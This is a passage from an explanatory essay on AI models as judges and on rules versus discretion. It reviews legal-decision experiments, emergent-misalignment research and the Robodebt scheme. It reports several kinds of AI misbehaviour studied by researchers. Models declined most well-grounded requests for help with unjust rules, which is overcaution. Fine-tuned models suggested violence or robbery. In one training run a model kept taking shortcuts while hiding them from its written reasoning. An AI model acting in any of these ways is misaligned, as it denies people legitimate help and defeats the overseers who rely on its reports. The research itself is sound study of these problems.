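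Some judges received an earlier tribunal decision that favored upholding the conviction because it didn't require this proof, and others received one that did require it. Spamann and Klöhn also made the defendant either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The judges were an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, while the precedent had no statistically significant effect. When 91 law students decided the same appeal, they followed the precedent and sympathy made little difference.

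Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began, and ran each of the four versions 25 times. Like the students, the model responded to precedent and not to sympathy. In the first version of the paper, Posner and Saran (2025) called their AI judge "a formalist judge, not a human judge". GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the precedent favored conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. It upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. In the other three versions of the appeal, the gap was between 3 and 16 points, too small to be significant with so few judges.

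The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more as the judges had. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the officer's work for reconciliation but dismissed that work as irrelevant. They also gave it a story by Lon Fuller in which five judges with different philosophies disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would overturn the officer's conviction, but when told to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When it applied legal realism, which emphasizes that judges look beyond formal law to morality and policy, it used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

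One change that did produce a sympathy effect was asking for a legal scholar's assessment of the trial court instead of a judge's ruling. But Posner and Saran report that this effect was the opposite of the judges', with more support for convicting the sympathetic man.

Later models gave less uniform results. Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times on seven models at different settings, and in 12 runs the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But Llama 4 Scout and one of the two GPT-4.1 runs favored the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about sympathy because they had to summarize the longest documents for it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own report that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

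### Kansas law or Nebraska law

Because most judges never see a war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated a 2024 study in which Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges a case about an ordinary car accident. A woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. She would receive the whole amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law, as it stood when the judges took part, would cap it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

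A judge in Wyoming must follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota follows a looser standard and must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived. They always placed the accident in one state and the friends' homes in the other, so the rule and the standard led to different states' laws. They also varied which of the two friends was more sympathetic.

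GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. Posner and Saran also tested seven other models:

| Decision-maker | Expected legal answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
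| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 chose the law of the friends' home state every time. This was right under South Dakota's standard but wrong under Wyoming's rule, which the model never applied, so it scored 50% despite being perfectly consistent.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between GPT-5 and the judges. Of the 61 judges, 48 had the South Dakota version, and Posner and Saran doubt that its standard has only one right answer. Under it, judges weigh several connections to each state, and the materials also allow them to consider which state has the better law. Only 22 of the 48 gave the expected answer. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 did, and two of the other three cited an exception for public policy. The gap between GPT-5 and the judges was much smaller under the clearer law, though 13 judges are too few for a precise estimate.

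### Error or equity

Altogether, 29 of the 61 judges departed from the expected answer. They may have made mistakes, or they may have understood what the law required and tried to do justice instead.

The published counts partly support both. In 19 of the 29 departures, the judge avoided the cap and gave the injured woman the full $750,000. Posner and Saran suggest that these judges found the cap unfair, and note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. But in the other ten departures, the judge applied the cap when the expected answer was the full award, and concern for an undercompensated victim can't explain that. Error explains many of the departures better. Of the 26 judges who departed from the South Dakota standard, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. They were counting the driver's move after the accident, although the legal test is where people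 lived when it happened.

Even the judges who avoided the cap on purpose were not practicing equity in Aristotle's sense, which is correcting a law in a case its maker did not foresee. A legislature that caps damages intends to reduce large awards, so a judge who avoids the cap because it reduces a large award disagrees with the law. She is like an officer who thinks the limit of 1,000 is too low and so waives the debt of a claimant who earns 1,010 every month. Sympathy for the defendant in the war-crimes appeal is even further from equity, because his later work for reconciliation doesn't change what he did during the war. Posner and Saran concede, though, that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of what he had intended.

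So neither experiment includes the kind of case that Aristotle thought required equity. GPT-5's perfect score shows that the model can apply a choice-of-law rule to facts the rule plainly covers, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle wages that arrived three months late.

Posner and Saran lean toward a more favorable view of the judges. They argue that departures from formal law can prevent absurd or unpopular results and so maintain public confidence. They add that if following precedent made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, law students would be better judges too. Posner made this point in April 2026 by asking an audience whether they would want law students to be judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

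The question is less decisive than it sounds. Experienced judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses or running a trial but worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant. A follower of Schauer could want a professional judge who handled precedents as the students did.

A study of bail in New York, which Posner and Saran discuss, can support either a formalist or a realist view of judging. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a predictive model could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime, partly because many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. A formalist would say that those judges defied the statute at the expense of the people they jailed. A realist might answer that they were adapting a statute too narrow for the public to accept.

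### Law or justice, but not a balance

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the conflict between rules and fairness more directly. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions on short written cases, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules.

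Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers told them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what judges would do instead of deciding for themselves. Asking for a prediction hadn't helped in the war-crimes appeal, where GPT-4o estimated that 17 or 18 of 25 judges would uphold the conviction whichever version it read.

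The models could take account of fairness, since a different instruction was enough to make it govern the outcome, but they seem to have had no way to give weight to fairness and the rule at once. If an agency told such a model to apply the benefit rules, the model would probably recover the 400 from the claimant with the late wages. Told to do what is just, it might waive her debt, but it might also waive the debt of the woman who earns 1,010 every month, whom the rule was meant to cover. An officer applying equity would treat the two women differently, because she would take the rule seriously and consider its purpose. The model's decision would depend heavily on whoever wrote the instruction, as Coan and Surden found with their prompts about originalism.

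Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim found a similar difficulty in moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several (quoted in Roth 2026, *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*). GPT-4 decided by the best overall consequences and essentially ignored an instruction to decide by moral duties. The later o3-mini followed that instruction but would not balance duties against consequences when asked to. Among the other models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human answers. These differences suggest that rigidity may depend on how a developer trains a model, and that results for one model may not hold for its successors.

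Language models can also be strict without being told to be. Katz has studied contracts in which one side runs into genuine hardship. People sometimes give up their rights or share the loss, but according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally correct.

### Requests to break bad rules

Models also meet rules as advisers, when a user wants help with getting around one. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, created 1,290 such requests, involving authorities that ranged from national governments to landlords. Some of the rules were just and properly applied. In the rest, the user had one of four grounds for breaking the rule:

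- the authority had no right to make it;
- its content was indefensible;
- the authority was applying it unfairly;
- the rule was sound, but the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models declined to help in 75.4% of cases where the user had good grounds, and they helped with 4.2% of requests to evade just rules. The user's grounds therefore made some difference, unlike the ethical symbol in the idle grammar, which never affects the output. But in 57.5% of the cases where the user had good grounds, the models discussed what was wrong with the rule or with applying it, so they often discussed the problem and still declined to help.

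Requests for a justified exception, the category closest to equity, received the least help, at 22.7%. Requests involving rules from an authority with no right to make them received the most, at 32.9%. Models also varied widely. A small version of GPT-5.4 helped least, at 7.7%. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the well-grounded requests but also with a third of the requests to evade just rules, so it was more willing to help overall but not much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

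Gemini 3 Pro wrote the cases, inventing the users and their problems. GPT-5.4 then classified each response, including whether it helped the user, without being told which model had produced it. Two human reviewers checked 200 classifications and agreed closely about which responses helped. They thought GPT-5.4 too readily credited models with discussing the rule's defects, so the true rate of such discussion is probably below 57.5%.

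The most disputable part of the study is its premise that helping was right. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which, according to an automated check, a reasonable person would immediately see the injustice. But a chatbot has only the user's account and usually can't verify it. Schauer's point about the asymmetry of authority applies here, because a developer has to choose a policy for everyone who might send the same message, including people who are lying or have misread the rule. Pattison and colleagues also counted a response as declining if it offered sympathy and explained how to appeal. Aquinas might have preferred that response, since he let people depart from the law on their own only when the danger was too sudden to consult anyone.

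Caution about dangerous information explains only some of the refusals. The models still declined 59.6% of the time when a separate check found that helping required no hazardous knowledge.

### How consistent the models are

Scalia valued rules partly because they treat like cases alike, and models seem to have an advantage here. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper interprets this as a sign of greater accuracy, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

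A program can pass that test of accuracy without reading the case file. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime. The average sentence is 8 years, and the judges differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A program that always printed "9.5 years" would differ from it by only 1.5 years.

Models are also less consistent in some settings than in others. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented disputes. Some models changed their answers on up to half of the questions, even with the same wording and randomness set to zero. Harvard Law School describes a student project by Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to see whether they could stand in for an ordinary reader of legal texts. She found they don't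 yet interpret texts as people do.

Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments could also sway every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. Two claimants with the same facts might therefore get different decisions if only one had a good lawyer. Human judges respond to good arguments as well, and up to a point they should. Posner and Saran couldn't measure this effect because they reused briefs that earlier researchers had written for both sides.

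Many legal questions, such as what a "reasonable person" would have done, have no expected answer to score a model against. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports a study in which chatbots came close to human judgments in some areas but showed worrying tendencies in others. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that even a perfect match with ordinary opinion wouldn't remove the judge's discretion. In their view, deciding whether a legal term covers a case partly means deciding what ought to happen, and a prediction of what most people would say has no democratic authority to settle that.

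### What a written case leaves out

The judges in these experiments may have performed worse than they would in real cases. In the car accident study, they had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Nobody's money or liberty depended on the answer. The models' results are limited too, because running GPT-5 200 times is more like asking one person the same questions repeatedly than like polling 200 judges. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

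A single decision about an invented case also can't test the realists' main claim, which concerns what happens over many years. If a judge stretches a rule to avoid a harsh result, an appeal court may reverse her, other judges may adopt her reading, or the legislature may change the law, as the British government did after Danielle Johnson won her case. Whether such departures improve the law overall depends on these responses, and the experiments end before any of them could occur.

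These experiments also begin after the facts have been settled. A fictional colleague had already established where the friends lived, how the woman was hurt and what her injuries were worth before the judges and GPT-5 received the car accident case. Much of the work in a benefit office is finding out facts like these, including why a claimant's wages all arrived in March.

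## Whether ethical evaluation is a separable part of a language model

The models that Katz and Zamir tested would follow the law or do what was just, depending on the instruction, as though ethics were a separate component that could be switched on or off. Ethics is such a component in Startari's grammar, where a single symbol represents it and a single rule deletes that symbol. Nobody writes a language model's internal rules by hand, so ethics isn't assigned a symbol there, but training might still produce something comparable. Researchers have tested this by training models to behave badly in one narrow way and checking what else changes.

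### How training spreads what a model learns

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word. Training compares the model's predictions with real text, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The same parameters help the model complete a line of code and a sentence of medical advice, so training on one example changes numbers that many other tasks rely on. What a model learns about cruelty or promises is therefore spread over parameters that are also used for other tasks. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, can spread its effects in the same way. Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a topic or a tone of voice, but these patterns usually involve many numbers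 at once, and no programmer designed them to represent anything.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. They called this emergent misalignment, with "misaligned" roughly meaning harmful or hostile to people. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is probably the fairer estimate of how the model behaved in general.

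As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment, which also depended on whether the assistant seemed to be harming an unsuspecting user or helping a teacher.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on them. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. One copy trained only on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.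 The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, when the researchers rewarded it for inaccurate answers.

Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to eliminate the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, at least by the researchers' measure.

If a benefit agency fine-tuned a model on its old case files, its officers' mistakes might make the model broadly misaligned as well as bad at arithmetic, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, they got broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

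### Why the lesson spreads

Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation for why training a model on insecure code also changes its behavior on unrelated tasks. In the first, bad examples are evidence about the sort of author who would write them, and training shifts the model towards that author, whose character then shows on every topic. In the second, the tasks share parameters, so the adjustments that make insecure code more likely also happen to affect unrelated behavior.

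Wang and colleagues' findings fit the first kind better. The team compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found patterns associated with disreputable characters. The most influential pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some of the o3-mini models also wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona".

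These characters probably come from models' initial training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of similar patterns in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterward. Both results suggest that fine-tuning draws on existing connections.

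If a bad character is a pattern, a developer might be able to delete it. Nadaf tried something similar on a 14-billion-parameter model. He identified a small group of patterns that separated reckless speakers from careful ones and blocked them throughout a fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random group of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the patterns also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training examples, and three attempts to remove the trait after training failed.

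When Nadaf repeated the original comparison on his model, the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The control result that makes the original finding interesting therefore didn't reproduce in the model's answers, though he found a small difference in the expected direction at the first step of training.

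### Eight kinds of misconduct

If ethical conduct depended on one component, damaging it should make a model's conduct worse in every respect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this more directly than earlier studies by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measuring eight kinds of misconduct separately. They excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained controls on the same questions with harmless answers, and these controls barely changed.

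They scored each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterward has a shift of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A model that goes from 0% to 40% has the same shift. The table gives averages over the 13 sets for four of the models.

| Model | All eight kinds | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination |
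|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but hardly changed otherwise. The models already deceived at rates between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, so Gemma's deception score represents a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Ministral got worse at everything, but it also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture.

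The results make "broad" misalignment look less uniform than it did in the early reports. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code examples produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also consider the cause of the spread unresolved, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

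*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) finds that models can represent moral judgment, perceived harm and refusal separately, though the degree of separation varies between model families. A refusal may therefore be poor evidence of how a model would judge the ethics of a request. This would fit the behavior of the models that criticized an unjust rule but still declined to help anyone break it.

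### Penalizing the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something like Startari's ethical trace to read. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts (ways of scoring well on a task without really doing it) was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

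*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

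The model therefore kept taking shortcuts after it stopped writing about them. Google could still detect them because it checked the solutions as well as the reasoning. This was a single run, and a shortcut isn't an ethical consideration, so the result can't show what would happen to a model penalized for writing about fairness. But it is a reason not to assume that when a word disappears from a model's reasoning, whatever produced the word has disappeared too.

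### Cultivated judgment or a chain of command

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In most matters, it prefers cultivating good values and judgment to relying on rules, arguing as Aristotle did that rules fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder for a manipulative user to argue away, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions where a mistake could be catastrophic.

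It also warns that if a developer trains a model to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional subject, even when this does the user no good, the model might learn more than the rule. It might become the kind of system that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, gives more weight to explicit authority. It sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules take precedence over instructions from businesses that build on its models, which take precedence over instructions from users. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a business or user can change. People can find out in advance what a model is supposed to do and who can change those rules, which is much of what Scalia wanted from law. Under the Model Spec, models are also supposed to consider the purpose behind an instruction, so the two documents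 differ less than this contrast suggests.

Emergent misalignment lends some support to Anthropic's worry, because it shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training. The security-course control also suggests that the apparent reason for a behavior affects what a model learns from it, which would favor explaining rules over merely drilling them. But the examples in these experiments taught bad conduct, which is much worse than applying a sensible rule too rigidly, and Wang and colleagues' models stayed aligned after training on thousands of examples of correct advice. None of these experiments tested which approach generalizes better, which would require training one copy of a model on rules and another on reasons, then comparing them on cases new to both.

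### What 56 principles require

Both approaches state at least some of their guidance in ordinary language, so Kant's problem applies to them too, since a model has to apply "be helpful" or "avoid harm" to a particular conversation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Asimov's laws. After a passenger said that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe.

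They then measured how often models agree about what a principle requires. They adapted 56 principles from an earlier Claude constitution, published in 2023, and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each. At least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations on 20 of the principles, and in more than 85% on two of those.

One dissenter is enough to break unanimity among five models. If each model independently had a 10% chance of answering "no", the panel would fail to be unanimous about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.41). For that rate to reach 85%, each model would need roughly a one-in-three chance of giving the minority answer. The figures for the two worst principles therefore reflect serious disagreement, but a principle just above 50% may have been fairly clear to most of the panel.

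Some of the disagreement may also come from how the researchers adapted the principles. The originals were instructions for choosing the better of two replies. The new versions were absolute requirements, such as that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". It is hard to say whether a soup recipe meets that requirement, but one can easily choose between two recipes without deciding whether either does. The models' disagreements may often have been about whether a principle applied at all, and deciding that is part of ethical judgment.

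He and colleagues had one model read five principles in 12 ways, based on methods lawyers use to interpret statutes, and revised the wording until the readings mostly agreed. For example, "discourage and oppose" torture became "not promote or condone" it. A soup recipe now clearly complies, but so does a reply that discusses torture with complete indifference. Most people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, though He and colleagues acknowledge that some revisions did change it. An agency that clarified its benefit rules this way would get more consistent decisions but might unintentionally change its policy.

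### Context, considerations and judgment

A good judge should change her answer when the facts change in a way that matters, so consistency isn't always a virtue. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas, each of which offered a reason to break a moral rule such as "do not kill". In the basic versions, 19 of the models usually kept the rule. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most of the resulting shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule, and models that kept the rule more firmly at the start shifted just as much.

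In a survey of 132 people, the respondents' judgments shifted too. Family ties had the largest effect on them, while most of the models shifted most when the benefits were spelled out. A model could agree with people about the basic dilemmas and still respond to different changes in them.

It is hard to tell whether these shifts reflect good judgment. The rewritten dilemmas were meant to keep the same outcomes, so a description of terrified screams mostly emphasizes suffering that was already there. Such a model might grant a waiver to a claimant who writes movingly about her late wages but refuse one to a claimant who states the same facts plainly. Yet an officer might reasonably treat a vivid account as a sign that the hardship is real.

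In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute the claim that language models miss what matters in a moral dilemma. An earlier test had scored models' essays against philosophers' checklists of moral considerations. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists instead. Checklists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68.2% to 71.9% for the same models' essays. So the models could identify considerations that they left out of their essays.

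However, a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 86.2%, a higher share than one of the three leading models, though its essays scored only 53.5%. Writing a good checklist seems to be easier than writing a good essay. Zhu and Lazar accept that organizing considerations into a sound answer is a different task, and they cite sceptics who think existing tests show moral performance but not moral competence.

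The experiments on emergent misalignment lend some support to that distinction. Aristotle thought that virtue requires a settled character, and a person who had one wouldn't start recommending bank robbery after being taught incorrect car maintenance. A model that does so may have behaved well beforehand without having practical wisdom in his sense. It may still have been judging in the weaker sense of working out what someone ought to do in a particular case, since people of unsteady character also do that.

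A complete list of considerations would not settle it either. An officer could list everything that counted for and against recovering the 400, from the payroll breakdown to the claimant's rent, and score well on Zhu and Lazar's test, yet still recover the money because she recovers every debt.

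## Government systems that removed or kept case-by-case discretion

Governments began taking individual decisions away from officials in the 1960s. Until then, officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department decided which students were gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much each should get. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

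Computers took over this work in stages, because automating one step of a decision meant standardizing the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law specified the assessment in enough detail for the computer to decide alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

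Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Since a reform that year, cameras have photographed license plates and a computer has issued fixed fines. The reform also took away prosecutors' power to make that reduction.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies passed to the people who turn the law into decision trees, such as system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. When these people programmed the rules on students' travel expenses, for example, they used an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected. This is stronger evidence for Coan and Surden's idea that judgment reappears elsewhere than their own small simulation, because the choice affected real students. But someone interpreting a travel rule may not be considering what students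 ought to get.

Bovens and Zouridis don't want to bring back the old officials, partly because software won't look out of the window to see who came by car. They also cite a 2000 study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that decisions were legally much better when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that a half-automated office may therefore be worse than either a fully automated or a fully manual one.

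They worry more about rigidity, since a program that ignores a person's circumstances can be arbitrary too. They recommend hardship clauses, published decision trees, and a guarantee that staff will assess a citizen's situation on request. Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands later showed how much harm a benefit system can do without such protections.

### Robodebt

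Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the scheme used yearly totals from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked:

1. The program took a person's income for the year and divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
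3. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person for evidence that they hadn't underreported their income.
4. If they didn't provide it, the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns 1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Her average is

(13 × 1,000) / 26 = 500

so the program treats her as earning 500 throughout the year. Suppose also that she claimed a benefit only while she was out of work, and truthfully reported an income of zero. She owes nothing. But if the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100, the average implies that she received (500 − 100) × 0.5 = 200 too much each fortnight, or 2,600 in all. For a neighbor who earned 500 every fortnight, the average would be exactly right.

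Many people on benefits don't have such regular incomes. According to The Conversation, pay varied between pay periods for around 53% of Australian casual workers in 2014. It also quotes a student who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a benefit for the next six, much like the woman in the example.

People who didn't reply got a debt as well. The government pursued Deanna Amato for $2,754, charged her a penalty and seized her tax refund, but she knew nothing about the debt because the letters had gone to an old address. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes the test case she brought. In November 2019, shortly before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, and the Federal Court made orders both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times reported that the government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure were unlawful.

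By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

Before Robodebt, Australian officials seldom averaged incomes. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result would be reliable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Robodebt still averaged incomes but left most of the checking to recipients.

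Malpas, in *The necessity of judgment*, sees the scheme as typical of a wider move away from human judgment. The scheme did remove judgment from decisions about individual debts. But the law it broke was fairly mechanical, since benefits depended on fortnightly income. A program with everyone's payslips could have applied that law correctly without discretion. An officer could have correctly assessed the woman who was out of work for half the year by checking her income in the right fortnights, which takes no practical wisdom.

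### The warnings about Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Officials knew about both problems before the scheme began. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The same year, the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. After Social Services objected, Human Services removed the references to averaging from a brief for the minister. The proposal that went to the Cabinet's spending committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging either, and it said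 that the way officials assessed income would not change.

Later checks didn't stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Some claimants won appeals. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and other claimants couldn't easily learn of the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

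So some human judgment remained in Robodebt. Lawyers correctly judged that averaging was probably unlawful, and other people, under strong pressure to save money, decided to go ahead. The scheme saved little labor, because its online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and it never produced the promised savings.

In 2020 the government agreed to cancel the averaged debts and refund what people had paid. It paid a further $112 million in 2022 to settle a class action. The Federal Court approved a second settlement, with $475 million in compensation, on 23 June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which would make the average payment roughly $3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, eligible claimants can choose either a fixed payment, which is set by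 rule and should arrive by March 2027, or an individual assessment, which requires case-by-case judgment and should lead to payments starting in mid-2028.

Reuters (2025) put total repayments and compensation at $2.4 billion. That figure is close to the sum of all the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes about $1 billion that the government had claimed but never collected.

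The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain in plain language how such decisions work, and that they make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed much the same in 2002.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Australian government lost once it had to defend income averaging in court, but Dutch courts upheld a ruinous interpretation of the childcare benefit rules for years.

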